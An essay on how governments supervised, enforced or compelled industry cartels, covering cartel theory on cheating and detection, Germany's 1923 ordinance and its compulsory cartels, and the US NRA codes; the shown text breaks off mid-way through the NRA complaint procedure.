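# State-sanctioned cartels: how governments monitored industry agreements, and what this suggests for AI developers

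## Why cartel members cheat and what a government can add

A cartel is an agreement among rival firms to limit competition, for example over price, output, capacity or sales territory. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a survey of the empirical research, notes that US and European Union law now forbids virtually all agreements in which private producers fix prices or divide markets. Outside the United States the prohibition is fairly recent. For much of the twentieth century many governments permitted cartels, and some supervised them, enforced their terms or ordered firms to join. A cartel is state-sanctioned if a government does any of these things. The subject is topical again in 2026 because AI developers have proposed or signed government-backed agreements on safety and on how fast they advance their systems.

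Cartels have the same internal weakness whether or not a government backs them. Each member does best by secretly breaking the agreement while the others keep to it.

### The gain from breaking an agreement

Suppose, with invented figures, that a product costs $60 a unit to make and that cartel members have agreed to charge $100. Each sells 1,000 units and earns $40,000. One member quietly offers $95, wins customers from its rivals and sells 1,500 units, which raises its profit to $52,500. The other members have the same incentive. If they all charge $95, none gains customers from the others, each earns about $35,000, and each is now tempted to try $90. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma because each firm earns more by cheating, whatever the others do, but they all earn less than if they had all kept to the agreement.

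The prospect of meeting again next year can keep firms from cheating. In the standard calculation, which Levenstein and Suslow give, n equal members share a monopoly profit Π in every period. A member that undercuts slightly takes nearly all of Π once, after which the cartel collapses and the extra profit is gone. A member that complies receives Π/n in every period. If a dollar next period is worth δ dollars today, that stream is worth Π/(n(1 − δ)), and complying is at least as profitable as cheating when δ ≥ 1 − 1/n. Two firms need a δ of at least 0.5 and ten firms need 0.9, so a larger group needs more patient members. The evidence on group size is much less clear. In one US sample that Levenstein and Suslow report, 52 percent of cartels with ten or fewer members lasted six years or more, against 64 percent of the larger ones. Large cartels usually had an industry association to run them.

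The algebra also assumes that everyone sees the undercutting at once and knows how to respond. Real members first have to agree on terms, which may mean a price for every product grade and class of customer and a quota (a share of output or sales) for every firm. Then they have to detect and penalize violations. Even a cartel that manages all this faces competition from outsiders, firms in the same market that have not joined. A high cartel price encourages these outsiders to expand, and the cartel's penalties do not apply to them.

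### Detecting secret price cuts

In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), the economist George Stigler took it as an axiom that a cartel must enforce any agreement its members could profitably violate, and he argued that enforcement is mostly a matter of detecting violations. Once rivals know about a price cut, they match it, and the cheater's advantage disappears. Members therefore cheat through secret discounts, and a cartel that detects these slowly has to keep its price close to the competitive level so that members have little to gain by cheating.

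The more customers a cartel member offers secret discounts, the more likely a rival is to find out. If q is the chance that a rival hears of any one discount, the chance that the rival hears of at least one discount among n customers is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at only 0.01, discounts to 100 customers give a 63 percent chance of exposure, and discounts to 1,000 make it almost certain. Because discounts to a few large buyers are easier to hide than discounts to many small ones, Stigler predicted that cartel members would keep to the agreed price with small buyers but undercut it for large ones. Later evidence is mixed. Levenstein and Suslow cite a statistical study in which US export cartels with larger buyers dissolved sooner, but the citric acid and vitamin cartels of the 1990s overcharged companies as large as Coca-Cola and Kellogg.

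If nobody reports the discount, rivals have to infer it from customers switching sellers, which customers also do for ordinary reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (Carlton and Peltzman, 2010) compares the problem to a game played with a possibly loaded die. A player who loses 20 of 50 rounds, when chance would give about 15 losses, may just be unlucky, but bad luck is hard to believe if the player loses 400 of 1,000.

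Stigler worked out how much business a cheater could take before its rivals' losses looked suspicious. In one case he assumed ten sellers and 100 buyers, with each buyer returning to its usual seller nine times in ten. The cheater could gain about 5 percent in extra sales from each rival, or some 50 percent in all. If the nine rivals pooled their records, the limit fell to about 29 percent. But Stigler pointed out that one of the firms supplying the figures may be the cheater.

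Stigler's preferred remedy was to fix market shares, inspect output and make firms that exceed their quotas compensate the rest. A firm that cannot keep the gains from extra sales has no reason to cut its price. Stigler observed that legal cartels used this method widely, while illegal ones had to worry about the records it left. Some illegal cartels used it anyway, including the citric acid cartel, where, according to Levenstein and Suslow, a company that sold more than its quota had to buy the following year from a member that had sold less than its own.

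A government can give cartel members the information they lack about each other's prices, and Denmark's apparently did so by accident. Danish producers of ready-mixed concrete posted list prices openly but gave confidential discounts, often of more than a quarter. In October 1993 the antitrust authority decided to collect actual invoice prices from 18 production sites and publish them firm by firm, hoping that buyers would shop around. Within a year the average price of the two reported grades had risen by 15 to 20 percent, while inflation ran at 1 to 2 percent. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, concluded that publication had let the firms see each other's prices and compete less hard. Construction was recovering at the time, which might have raised prices anyway. But plants had ample spare capacity, wages and energy prices were flat,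 and cement had become cheaper. The increase was also steepest around Aarhus, where the sampled plants supplied almost the whole local market. The case is small, and publication could have had this effect without a formal agreement among the firms, but the result is close to what Stigler's theory predicts. The authority stopped publishing the prices in 1996.

### A condition for compliance

A simple inequality puts detection, punishment and the future of the agreement together. A member complies if

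G ≤ p(F + V)

where G is the gain from cheating, p the chance of detection, F the fine and V the value to the member of the agreement continuing. The right-hand side is what a cheater can expect to lose. The figures below are invented, and G is 10 throughout.

| Situation | p | F | V | p(F + V) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside help | 0.2 | 0 | 30 | 6 | Cheats |
| Reporting doubles the chance of detection | 0.4 | 0 | 30 | 12 | Complies |
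| A fine, with no better detection | 0.2 | 25 | 30 | 11 | Complies |
| Reporting, but members expect a collapse | 0.4 | 0 | 10 | 4 | Cheats |
| A fine, but members expect a collapse | 0.2 | 25 | 10 | 7 | Cheats |
| Reporting and a fine, members expect a collapse | 0.4 | 25 | 10 | 14 | Complies |

When members value the agreement at V = 30, either better reporting or a fine is enough to deter cheating. With these numbers, neither is enough alone once V drops below 25, and at V = 10 the government needs both. V depends largely on expectations. Members may expect outsiders to take the market, a court to strike down the scheme, or each other to leave, and the fear that others will leave can be self-fulfilling.

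The inequality does not account for mistakes. A firm whose sales drop may blame a cheater when demand has merely fallen. Levenstein and Suslow describe a theory by Edward Green and Robert Porter in which this causes price wars even though nobody has cheated, and the threat of such wars keeps members from cheating. They found that successful cartels avoid this expensive deterrent and instead try to find out what happened. The Sugar Institute, a trade body of US refiners, worked rather like a court in which an accused firm could prove its innocence. Several European cartels sent their sales and production figures to a Swiss company, Fides, which returned only the totals.

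### How long cartels last

Cartels often last for years, although many economists concluded from Stigler's argument that they collapse quickly. Levenstein and Suslow found that the median duration in a wide range of studies was five to six years. Many cartels end within a year, many others last between five and ten years, and a few survive for decades. In their own set of 19 industries, with 50 episodes of collusion, the median was six years, and a few very long-lived cases such as diamonds raised the mean to 14. In *International Cartel Enforcement* (2001), Evenett, Levenstein and Suslow found an average of six years among 40 international cartels that US and European authorities prosecuted in the 1990s. For comparison, more than 60 percent of new US firms in the 1960s and 1970s left their industry within five years.

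Cheating was also a less common cause of collapse than the theory suggests. It ended only three of the 50 episodes, while entry by outsiders ended more than a third and failed bargaining about a quarter. Other studies of international cartels attribute between 24 and 59 percent of breakdowns to "cheating and disagreement", but that category combines secret violations with open quarrels over shares, so the figures are hard to compare. The low count does not mean that monitoring is unimportant. Levenstein and Suslow suspect that members of lasting cartels have already invested so much in monitoring one another that cheating has become a secondary problem.

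None of these samples is random. Prosecutors chose some of the cartels, and historians chose others because good records survived. An attempt that failed after a few weeks may have left no record, which would make the average too high. Stigler worried about the opposite error, since a conspiracy that lasts is less likely to be discovered.

Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?*, showed that estimates of typical cartel lifespan based on discovered cartels can be too high or too low. If some cartels are much more fragile than others, the estimate is too high, because the fragile ones collapse before anyone finds them. If some are much easier to discover than others, the estimate is too low. Using data on 224 discovered US cartels, which lasted 5.8 years on average, they judged the bias to be modest and estimated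 that a cartel has about a 17 percent chance each year of collapsing or being discovered. This supports the five-to-six-year figure, although that figure comes from illegal cartels, which had to hide.

Legal cartels are easier to count than illegal ones, but their dates can mislead, because a cartel can stay in force on paper for years while its members ignore it. A sample of Japanese export cartels lasted ten years on average, the longest average in the survey, and Levenstein and Suslow credit the Japanese state's active support. They also cite a British government inquiry which found that firms in some industries had carried out their agreements only in part or not at all.

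### Five degrees of state involvement

Governments have dealt with cartels in ways that differ a good deal in what they add to the members' own efforts. From the weakest to the strongest:

- Toleration: the state does not prosecute the cartel, and leaves its members to police it.
- Registration: firms must report their agreement to a public authority, which may or may not publish it.
- Exemption with review: a legal rule shields specified agreements from competition law, and an authority checks whether they stay within the permitted limits.
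- Enforcement: the state, or a body acting with its authority, punishes firms that break the agreement.
- Compulsion: the state orders firms to join.

A government that merely tolerates a cartel lets its members meet openly, exchange figures and agree on penalties, but does not force anyone to pay those penalties. According to Levenstein and Suslow, members of many international cartels before the Second World War assumed that their contracts were legal but that no third party would enforce them.

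*Sectoral influence on competition legislation* (Fellman and Shanahan, 2018), a study of sixteen mostly wealthy countries, found that registration laws were relatively common before 1975. A register entry may show how members meant to secure compliance, as the published Norwegian entries do. *Norwegian Cartels* examines those entries for the years 1954 to 1993. But an authority can register an agreement without checking whether members keep it. Norway had begun registering cartels in 1920, and Harm Schröter writes in the foreword to Fellman and Shanahan's *Regulating Competition* (2016) that even the Norwegian government hardly ever consulted the register. The register's director helped some industries form cartels.

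Under exemption with review, the American arrangement for exporters since 1918, an official does check, but usually for harm to competition or to the public. A firm that secretly undercuts its partners may break the cartel's rules without breaking any condition of the exemption, so even strict review can leave the p and F that members face roughly unchanged.

The state takes over part of the policing only when it enforces the agreement, as the United States did with its industrial recovery codes of 1933 to 1935. Some historians explain the earlier regulation of American railroads in the same way. They argue that the companies had repeatedly failed to hold their own rate agreements together, and that the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator, could do it for them.

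Firms outside the cartel are a separate problem, and private cartels have sometimes sought the state's help against them. Evenett and colleagues describe how US producers of ferrosilicon, an alloy used in steelmaking, won import duties against foreign competitors by testifying that price competition was intense in years when they were fixing prices. The trade authorities reversed the duties after learning of the conviction. Compulsory membership, which Germany adopted for some industries, addresses the problem more directly by making domestic outsiders members. But it does not by itself reduce G, because a firm that was ordered to join has the same reason to undercut as one that joined freely, and it probably values the agreement's survival less.

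## Germany's 1923 cartel ordinance and the turn to compulsory cartels

Germany tried several of these degrees of state involvement within forty years. Its courts enforced cartel contracts from the 1890s, a special court supervised cartels from 1923, and from July 1933 a minister could order firms to join one. Kronstein and Leighton's *Cartel Control* (1946) is a hostile history of the system. Heinrich Kronstein had practiced cartel law in Mannheim and was working for the US Justice Department at the time.

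### Cartel contracts before 1923

In the leading case, an association of Saxon wood pulp producers, formed to prevent harmful competition and obtain reasonable prices, sued a member to make it keep to the agreement. A statute of 1869 had opened every trade to everyone, so the Reichsgericht, Germany's highest civil court, had to decide whether such a contract was lawful. In February 1897 the court ruled that it was. The judges reasoned that the public also suffers when prices fall far enough to endanger an industry, and that the legislature itself raised some prices through tariffs. *De-Nazifying by De-Cartelizing* (Crane, 2023) notes that the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defense from American railroads in the same year.

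German cartels could therefore ask a court to enforce their terms. In February 1933 the Reichsgericht treated undercutting a cartel price as unfair competition, on the ground that customers might wrongly assume the cheapest member was the most efficient. Cartels preferred to send disputes to their own arbitration tribunals, which could fine a member, award damages or expel it. Few members appealed, and the courts usually upheld the awards. In 1938 a Berlin appeal court accepted a tribunal that had tried a firm for undercutting, although one of its arbitrators sat on the board of the cartel's management company and had negotiated with the firm over the prices in dispute.

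The number of cartels grew, but nobody knows by how much. *Government and Business in Germany* (Marburg, 1964) cites an official inquiry that found 385 early in the century, an industry federation's count of 1,500 in 1923, and a government count of 3,000 in 1925. The economist Hermann Levy distrusted all such totals and questioned whether national statistics should include an agreement on room prices among a few Black Forest hotels.

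The state had gone further in coal and potash. Laws of March and April 1919 put producers into compulsory cartels, with a selling syndicate for each coal district and a single one for potash. The coal syndicates kept the form of private companies, but the economics minister could order reluctant firms to join. According to Tschierschky's *Review of the New Legislation Concerning Economic Agreements* (1932), a report for the League of Nations, the minister regularly gave such orders to minorities in the coal industry.

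### How the ordinance worked

The government issued its ordinance against the abuse of economic power on 2 November 1923, at the height of the hyperinflation, when many Germans blamed cartels for soaring prices. Officials said they wanted to restore a free market. Georg Lucas, who later presided over the court that the ordinance created, wrote that the idea came from general politics rather than cartel policy. Reichenthaler (2023), in *Das Kartellgericht der Weimarer Republik*, a legal history of that court, judges that the ordinance was at least partly a concession to public anger.

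Cartels remained legal. A new Cartel Court of five members supervised them, and nobody could appeal its decisions. The main provisions were these:

- Written form (Article 1): an agreement that was not in writing was void. This was meant to give officials a document to examine.
- Intervention (Articles 4 and 7): if an agreement endangered the economy or the common good, the economics minister could ask the court to void it or to forbid a particular way of carrying it out. The minister could also, without the court, give every member the right to leave at any time.
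- Exit (Article 8): a member could leave without notice for a weighty reason, such as an unreasonable restriction of its freedom in production, sales or pricing. The cartel had two weeks to challenge the withdrawal in the Cartel Court. If it did nothing, the withdrawal took effect.
- Boycotts and penalties (Article 9): a cartel needed the consent of the court's president before it could boycott a firm or cash in the security that a member had deposited, for instance to collect a fine. Either side could take the president's decision to the full court.
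- Dominant suppliers (Article 10): at the minister's request, the court could let customers withdraw from contracts whose terms or prices exploited a dominant position to the public's harm. This also covered trusts and single firms.

None of these provisions required a cartel to report its prices, quotas or violations. A First World War decree let officials demand information, but Kronstein and Leighton found that the government never linked the answers to any wider study of an industry.

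Officials left the policing of quotas to the cartels. If anything, the ordinance made cartels harder to hold together. In the compliance condition G ≤ p(F + V), Article 9 could reduce the fine F, because cartels now had to go through an official to penalize members. Article 8 could reduce V, the value of the agreement continuing, because members had more reason to expect others to leave. Article 8 may also have reduced secret cheating, since a firm that can leave openly has less need to cheat.

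### How often the powers were used

The minister's power to attack agreements produced almost no results in court. Kronstein and Leighton counted eight dissolution cases between November 1923 and October 1926, all of which ended in compromise. They found no dissolutions or annulled clauses under the ordinance in the German reports for the depression years that followed. The economics minister said in 1928 that he had handled 4,000 cases since 1923, which suggests a lot of informal bargaining but does not show what it achieved.

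Members used the exit right in Article 8 far more. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* article *German Cartel Regulation Under the Decree of 1923* (1936) describes Article 8 as the part of the ordinance that became most important in practice. The court narrowed this right early, ruling in February 1924 that a general slump did not justify leaving unless the cartel had caused it or it hit some members harder than others. In May 1924 the court rejected the case of a member that thought the cartel's price was too high, because the member had not alleged that the price was unethically high.

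Members were more likely to succeed when they complained about their treatment inside the cartel. The court let members leave over excessive penalties, unreasonable dues, unequal treatment, or management's failure to discipline all members equally. A cartel that overlooked cheating by some members therefore risked the others leaving lawfully, which gave it a reason to police everyone.

Cartel supporters complained that the court encouraged firms to leave on any pretext and then profit by undercutting the cartel's prices. Kronstein and Leighton thought the right to leave did little for the public, because many suits ended with the cartel buying off the member. Both complaints can be true, since a firm that can credibly threaten to leave can demand payment for staying. The published judgments probably understate how often members left, because a withdrawal needed no judgment if the cartel did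 not challenge it.

The Cartel Court enforced the boycott rule at first. In February 1927 it refused to let the Stahlwerksverband, the steel cartel, boycott a firm that would not join. The cartel pointed out that almost all iron merchants had accepted its rules, but the judges replied that many had joined only for fear of retaliation. In a 1930s case translated in *Memorandum* (1942), the court found that the radio industry's association and the manufacturer Telefunken had broken Article 9 by carrying out a contract without the president's consent. They had to pay a court fee of 2,500 Reichsmarks.

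Cartels could also use the rule as a bargaining tool. In 1931 a cartel tribunal ruled that the Dutch company Philips could not supply radio equipment to its own German subsidiary. The Cartel Court held that this ban was a boycott and needed a license. Within days the companies seem to have signed a new cartel agreement, which strengthened Philips's position and left the court with nothing to decide.

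The written-form rule did not cover spoken threats. A cartel could tell a customer it would stop deliveries without leaving a document, and Tschierschky wrote that the ordinance was powerless against such a threat.

### The emergency decrees of 1930 and 1931

Cartel prices became a bigger political problem in the depression because they fell so slowly. Between April 1930 and July 1931, they fell by about 10 percent, while prices in competitive markets fell by as much as 46 percent, according to newspaper figures cited by Kronstein and Leighton. The gap is indirect evidence that many members kept to their agreements, but the evidence is weak because the products differed and official prices can hide secret discounts.

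The government responded with a series of decrees, most of them against high prices. The table also includes the 1933 compulsory cartel law.

| Date | Main effect |
|---|---|
| 26 July 1930 | The government may void price agreements without going to the Cartel Court, and may cut import duties |
| 30 August 1930 | Cartels may no longer fix their customers' prices for goods and services from other suppliers |
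| 1 December 1930 | The government may set up compulsory cartels for sugar and potato starch |
| 16 January 1931 | Fixed retail prices for certain branded goods are void unless they fall by at least 10 percent |
| 8 December 1931 | Cartel prices and fixed resale prices must fall by at least 10 percent, and a Price Commissioner takes office |
| 15 July 1933 | The economics minister may create compulsory cartels, add outsiders to existing ones and ban new plants |

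The decree of July 1930 was narrower than the 1923 ordinance in that it covered only prices and terms of business. But it applied to spoken agreements and even recommendations if they had a harmful effect on prices, and it covered spoken threats, which the ordinance had not. The government no longer had to persuade an independent court, although the court's president still imposed the fines, which had no upper limit. By the time Tschierschky wrote, Prussia and Württemberg had each used the decree once to prohibit a price agreement.

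The August decree dealt with cartels that had extended their control to products made by other firms. The press had reported that the linoleum industry's organization fixed the prices at which dealers sold brass rods, cardboard and mouldings, which came from different suppliers.

The decree of December 1931 had the most direct sanction. Cartels had until 1 January 1932 to bring their prices at least 10 percent below the level of the previous June, or the agreements behind those prices would automatically lose their force. The government did not have to prove anything about secret conduct. Kronstein and Leighton report that the cartels made the cuts. The iron cartel used the order to its own advantage by offering 15 percent off to customers who promised to buy from one firm for two years. The government also cut wages, which critics thought canceled much of the benefit to buyers.

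While forcing prices down, the government also created new cartels. A decree of March 1931 combined all operating sugar factories in one organization and gave the food minister control over domestic quotas and price policy. The 1923 ordinance still applied to the sugar and starch cartels, except for Article 8, so their members had no exit right. In June 1932 the Reichsgericht refused to review an order that had placed a producer in a coal cartel. In a few industries, the republic had begun forcing firms into cartels and denying them the exit right before Hitler took office in January 1933.

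### Compulsory cartels after July 1933

The law of 15 July 1933 allowed the government to force firms across industry into cartels. Officials said they would use this power reluctantly, and only where an industry could not solve its own problems. Kronstein's *The Dynamics of German Cartels and Patents. II* (1942) reports that the managers of existing cartels quickly learned to use compulsion as a threat. Outsiders that refused to join and dissatisfied members thinking of leaving could both expect a decree.

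The minister could also forbid new plants and the expansion of old ones. This protected cartels from new competitors, which were the most common cause of cartel collapse in Levenstein and Suslow's sample. Kronstein adds that these bans ended the most bitter fights over production quotas.

A decree of July 1934 for firms that processed gems and industrial diamonds shows how such a cartel worked. It covered all existing firms in the trade and any that entered later. Each had to send the association its address and a list of its products within a week. A committee of members set prices and conditions of sale and could appoint investigators to look into violations. Members had to give the investigators the information they needed and open their books, though an accused firm could insist on a public accountant. The Cartel Court could fine a firm any amount for disobeying the minister's supervisory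 orders. A member could leave only by giving up the business or with the minister's permission.

These rules raised two terms in the compliance condition, the chance of detection and the penalty, but they gave unwilling members no reason to value the cartel's survival. Weaker members had less reason to value it from December 1934, when cartels began to need a license to raise prices. Kronstein's evidence is mainly decrees and judgments, which show what members were allowed to do, not how often they cheated.

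Court rulings further restricted firms in compulsory cartels. In March 1935 the Cartel Court ruled that once the government had ordered some firms into a cartel, the voluntary members could not leave either. In November 1937 the Reichsgericht held that a firm forced into a cartel was also bound by its arbitration clause, and so could not take its disputes to the ordinary courts.

The boycott rule was reversed in much the same way. In another decision of March 1935, the Cartel Court declared that a cartel must be free to use all necessary pressure on outsiders that had refused a proper invitation to join. Some later licenses gave the target a deadline to join "voluntarily", and a 1936 license allowed a boycott of a member that had left. But in October 1938 the court refused to let a cartel boycott a craftsmen's purchasing cooperative, on the grounds that Article 9 existed to protect genuine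 competition against private power.

It is unclear how much the new law increased the number of cartels. Kronstein wrote that both the number of cartels and the number of firms forced into them rose steeply, but Crane reports an estimate that shows a modest increase, from 2,100 cartels in 1930 to 2,500 in 1943. However, a compulsory order could bring many outside firms into an existing cartel without adding to the total.

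### Why critics called it a failure

Kronstein and Leighton subtitled their article "A Record of Failure" and were arguing against people who wanted the United States to replace its ban on cartels with European-style supervision. In their view, the ordinance failed because it never defined the public interest it was meant to protect. Without a standard for choosing between strong and weak producers, or between producers and customers, officials and judges tended to adopt the cartels' standards. The exit right made individual members responsible for defending the public, and cartels could pay them to stop.

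The record supports much of Kronstein and Leighton's argument. Within months of opening, the court took the position that it could not treat a high price as a reason to leave a cartel, so it was not going to restore competition. The argument is less convincing on the timing of the reversal on boycotts. They maintained that the authorities had begun giving in to cartels before National Socialism reached its full strength, but the German ruling they cite dates from March 1935, two years after Hitler became chancellor. Their better evidence comes from abroad, especially Switzerland, where the federal court approved a tobacco association's boycott of an outsider in 1936.

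The verdict also depends on what the ordinance was for. Its official purpose was to restore a free market, and it did not do that. But if Reichenthaler is right that politicians wanted to calm the public without changing the economic order, it may have done roughly what they expected. Protecting customers from cartels is also a separate matter from making cartel members keep their promises, which German cartels seem to have been rather good at, with help from the ordinary courts.

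Legal cartels may also have reduced innovation. Donges's *Cartel Membership and Innovativeness in Weimar Germany, 1924-1932* uses data on individual firms in markets that ranged from complete cartel control to little or none. It finds that firms in more heavily cartelized markets obtained significantly fewer high-value patents. Donges argues that cartels stabilized profits, which gave managers less reason to pay for risky research. This is a correlation across firms and could have another cause. For example, older industries with standardized products may find it easier to form cartels and also have less left to invent.

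### Did cartels help Hitler to power?

Senator Harley Kilgore, who led wartime hearings on German industry, wrote that the cartels' money and influence had made the Nazi seizure of power possible. The Decartelization Branch of the US occupation government, which had 94 lawyers and investigators at its peak, took a similar view. It claimed in one report that the industrialist Emil Kirdorf had used the coal cartel to collect money for the Nazis on every ton of coal.

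The evidence on money mostly contradicts them. The historian Henry Turner, whose work Crane summarizes, dismissed the coal levy as a myth. Turner found that in the republic's last years most of big business's political money went to the Nazis' conservative opponents, and that most of the business community backed Hindenburg against Hitler in the 1932 presidential election. The steelmaker Fritz Thyssen did give early and helped introduce Hitler to other industrialists, but he was an exception. Large donations came after Hitler became chancellor. At a meeting on 20 February 1933 industrialists promised three million Reichsmarks, and a week later the chemical company IG Farben paid in 400,000. This money helped Hitler consolidate power, and some of it may have been extorted.

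Crane defends a narrower claim, that a highly concentrated economy can make dictatorship easier even if its business leaders do not want one. Kronstein had made the related point in 1942 that German industry was so thoroughly organized by 1933 that a new regime could hardly have dismantled the cartels, and that the regime found them useful as instruments of control. This better explains why Hitler's government kept the cartels than how he came to power. The cartels may also have helped him gain power indirectly, since Turner found that his business support was concentrated among small firms that felt trapped between the cartels and the unions.

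Mass unemployment and deflation are a more direct explanation for the republic's collapse, and Kronstein himself began with them. Rigid cartel prices may have contributed by making the depression worse, but nobody in this dispute measured by how much. Evidence from other countries weakens the stronger claim that cartels lead to dictatorship. According to Kronstein and Leighton, cartels covered almost every branch of Norwegian industry in the 1920s, and Switzerland also developed powerful business associations. Neither country produced a dictatorship of its own in those years.

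## How the National Recovery Administration wrote and policed industry codes

On 16 June 1933, a month before Germany's general law on compulsory cartels, President Franklin Roosevelt signed the National Industrial Recovery Act. Under the act, each industry drew up a code of fair competition, which set rules on wages, hours and trade practices. Once the president approved a code, it became law for every firm in the industry, including those that had opposed it.

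Supporters of the Act blamed the Depression on "cut-throat" competition. According to *An Anatomy of a Cartel* (Taylor and Klein, 2008), these supporters also thought that cooperation within industries had worked well during the First World War. Many believed that higher wages would revive demand by giving workers more to spend. The Act combined these ideas by giving employers relief from antitrust law in exchange for accepting minimum wages, maximum hours and their workers' right to bargain collectively.

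### What the Act allowed

The U.S. *National Industrial Recovery Act* exempted approved codes, and anything a firm did to comply with them, from the antitrust laws. A trade association or similar group could apply for a code if it truly represented its industry and did not unfairly restrict membership. Before approving a code, the president had to find that it was not designed to promote monopoly or oppress small firms. He could also require firms to keep accounts and file reports as a condition of approval, which the German ordinance of 1923 had not required.

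If the president found abuses in an industry without a code, he could impose one after a public hearing. He could restrict imports that threatened to undermine a code. For the first year, he could also require every firm in an industry to hold a license, and revoke the licenses of violators. Domestic and foreign firms therefore had few legal ways to get around a code. The arrangement was due to expire after two years.

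### Drafting and approval

Companies negotiated their codes at national industry conferences, to which any firm could send a representative. A draft then went to an advisory board at the National Recovery Administration (NRA), the new agency in charge of the program. The board had a deputy administrator, two lawyers, and one representative each for labor, consumers and industry. Roosevelt gave final approval at first, but later delegated much of this work to the agency's head, former general Hugh Johnson.

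The NRA received more than 700 applications in the first six weeks. Taylor and Klein cite the historian Donald Brand's finding that officials could not review every clause, so the early codes came closest to what an unrestricted cartel would have written. Cotton textiles had a code before the end of July 1933 and lumber by 19 August, but zinc did not get one until March 1935.

Counts of the codes differ mainly because some include supplements for branches of an industry. VCU Libraries' *National Recovery Administration*, a short history of the agency, counts more than 540, while Taylor and Klein count 765 with supplements. The Alleghany News (1935), a North Carolina newspaper, reported in the program's last weeks that 757 basic and supplementary codes covered an estimated 18 million workers. One business could come under several dozen codes, and some employers had to pay the same workers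 different rates at different times of day.

### What the codes contained

Every code set minimum wages and maximum hours. Of 578 codes in one congressional study, 338 had a minimum of 40 cents an hour or more. Rates often varied by region and sex. In one code that the National Recovery Administration summarized, the minimum in southern plants was 35 cents for men and 30 cents for women.

The trade-practice clauses were far more varied, and a 1937 government study sorted them into about 130 categories. Most of the examples below come from Taylor and Klein. The cotton limits appear in the National Recovery Administration's official collection, *Codes of Fair Competition*.

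| Industry | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fishing tackle | No sales below the "reasonable cost of production and distribution" |
| Boots and shoes | Higher prices for orders with special boxes or labels |
| Cotton textiles | Limits on the hours that mills in some branches could run their machines |
| Iron and steel | No new blast furnaces, and no new open-hearth or Bessemer steel capacity |
| Hosiery | Weekly reports on shipments, and monthly reports on production, costs, stocks, equipment, wages and hours |
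| Ice | No luring away a competitor's employees |

Machine-hour limits restrained output without giving each mill a quota. They were also fairly easy to check, since it is harder to hide a mill running at night than a few extra bales in a shipment. TIME counted some form of price control in 510 of the 677 codes then in force, and the NRA even fixed the price of a shampoo.

Codes that banned selling below cost often let firms do so to match a competitor's price. This exception protected honest firms from losing customers to a price cutter, but it also let one undetected violation give other firms a lawful reason to cut their prices.

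A code authority, usually drawn from the industry itself, administered each code. It collected the required reports and watched for violations. Industry executives were well placed to do this because they knew their trade and had a strong motive to catch rivals cheating. But they also competed with the firms whose books they might inspect, and in many industries the largest firms had the most influence over the code authority.

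### Open price filing

More than 400 codes required open price filing, which addressed the secret discounts that Stigler later put at the center of cartel theory. Each firm sent its price list and terms of sale to the code authority, and its competitors could learn what it charged. To change a price, the firm had to file a revised list. In codes with a waiting period, the new price took effect a set time after the code authority received the list. Once a filed price took effect, the firm had to charge it, and selling for less violated the code.

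The waiting period removed most of the reward for cutting prices, even openly. A firm that quietly offers $95 while its rivals charge $100 gains until they find out. If it has to file the $95 price in advance, its rivals can file $95 too, lagging only by the time they take to hear of the cut and respond. After that, the firm earns less than if it had kept charging $100.

NRA officials became uneasy about this. One approval order issued under Johnson let an industry's code take effect without its waiting period, "pending my further order". Firms still had to file their prices, but a firm that lowered its price could now charge the new price at once and would win some customers before its rivals caught up.

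Public purchasing agents, who were legally required to buy from the lowest bidder, also complained that they kept receiving identical bids, because many codes obliged every bidder to quote its filed price. In July 1934 the National Recovery Administration announced that firms could bid up to 15 percent below their filed prices on public contracts. If an industry showed that this was damaging its prices, Johnson could reduce the margin to as little as 5 percent. The identical bids are evidence that firms kept to their filed prices when selling to the government. They are weaker evidence about sales to private customers, because rivals can often compare public bids afterwards but rarely see private invoices.

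### The Reemployment Agreement and the Blue Eagle

Roosevelt did not want to wait months for hundreds of industries to finish their codes, so on 24 July 1933 he announced the President's Reemployment Agreement, popularly called the blanket code. *Buy Now! Buy Here!* (Taylor, 2007) describes it as a contract between an individual employer and the president. The employer promised to pay at least 35 to 40 cents an hour, cap the working week at 30 to 40 hours, and recognize collective bargaining. The promise held until the employer's industry had a code.

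The agreement was formally voluntary and, as the International Labour Office noted, was due to end on 31 December 1933. In December Roosevelt extended it by declaring that any firm still displaying the program's emblem on or after 1 January 1934 had accepted its terms.

That emblem was the Blue Eagle, with the slogan "We Do Our Part". An employer who signed the agreement, or whose industry already had a code, could collect posters and stickers at the post office and use the emblem on products and in advertisements. Post offices displayed an "honor roll" of local signers. Consumers could sign a card promising to support NRA members and receive a lapel pin or window sticker. A firm with an eagle was also supposed to buy supplies from other complying firms. Johnson had told the public in August that losing the eagle would mean "economic death".

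The threat of a boycott adds lost sales to the compliance condition used earlier, alongside the fine and the value of the agreement continuing. In Taylor and Klein's model, too, a strong boycott can make up for a weak fine. The threat's effect depends on the sales an owner expects to lose, so the emblem could work even if shoppers ignored it, provided owners believed that shoppers paid attention. At first many owners apparently believed this. Johnson reported that 96 percent of commercial and industrial firms had signed up by November 1933. Shopkeepers without employees, whom the Act did not cover, asked for eagles because they feared a boycott.

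A boycott works only if customers can go elsewhere. On 27 November 1933, 17 of the 20 restaurants in Chambersburg, Pennsylvania, gave up their eagles together, saying that the restaurant code would ruin them. That left three restaurants for anyone who wanted to honor the boycott. Taylor also sampled advertisements in three newspapers and found that about half of the advertisements showed the eagle until November 1933, after which the share fell steadily.

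The best-known holdout was Henry Ford, who refused to sign the automobile code although his company already offered better wages and hours than the code required. Historians suggest that he objected to the guarantee of union rights and to a clause requiring firms to open their books to the code board. Several state governments announced that they would stop buying Fords, and Chevrolet and Chrysler advertised their Blue Eagle emblems. Ford still kept its market share. Taylor warns against reading too much into this, because the emblem was mainly meant to inform shoppers about unfamiliar firms, and everyone knew why Ford did not have one.

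### From a complaint to a court

For more than two months after the first eagles appeared, the NRA had no procedure for taking one away. It set up a Compliance Division in October 1933, with 54 state and branch offices and about 1,400 staff. A complaint could go through the following stages:

1. A worker, competitor or customer complained in writing. The complaint could go to the industry's code authority or to the state office, and in January 1934 the National Recovery Administration's *Manual for adjustment of complaints by State directors and code authorities* (1934) set out instructions for both.
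2. If the state office took the case, a field officer investigated and tried to persuade the firm to comply.
3. If the violation continued, the local compliance director invited the owner to the office to discuss it. The director could explain the rules and threaten further action, but could not punish anyone.
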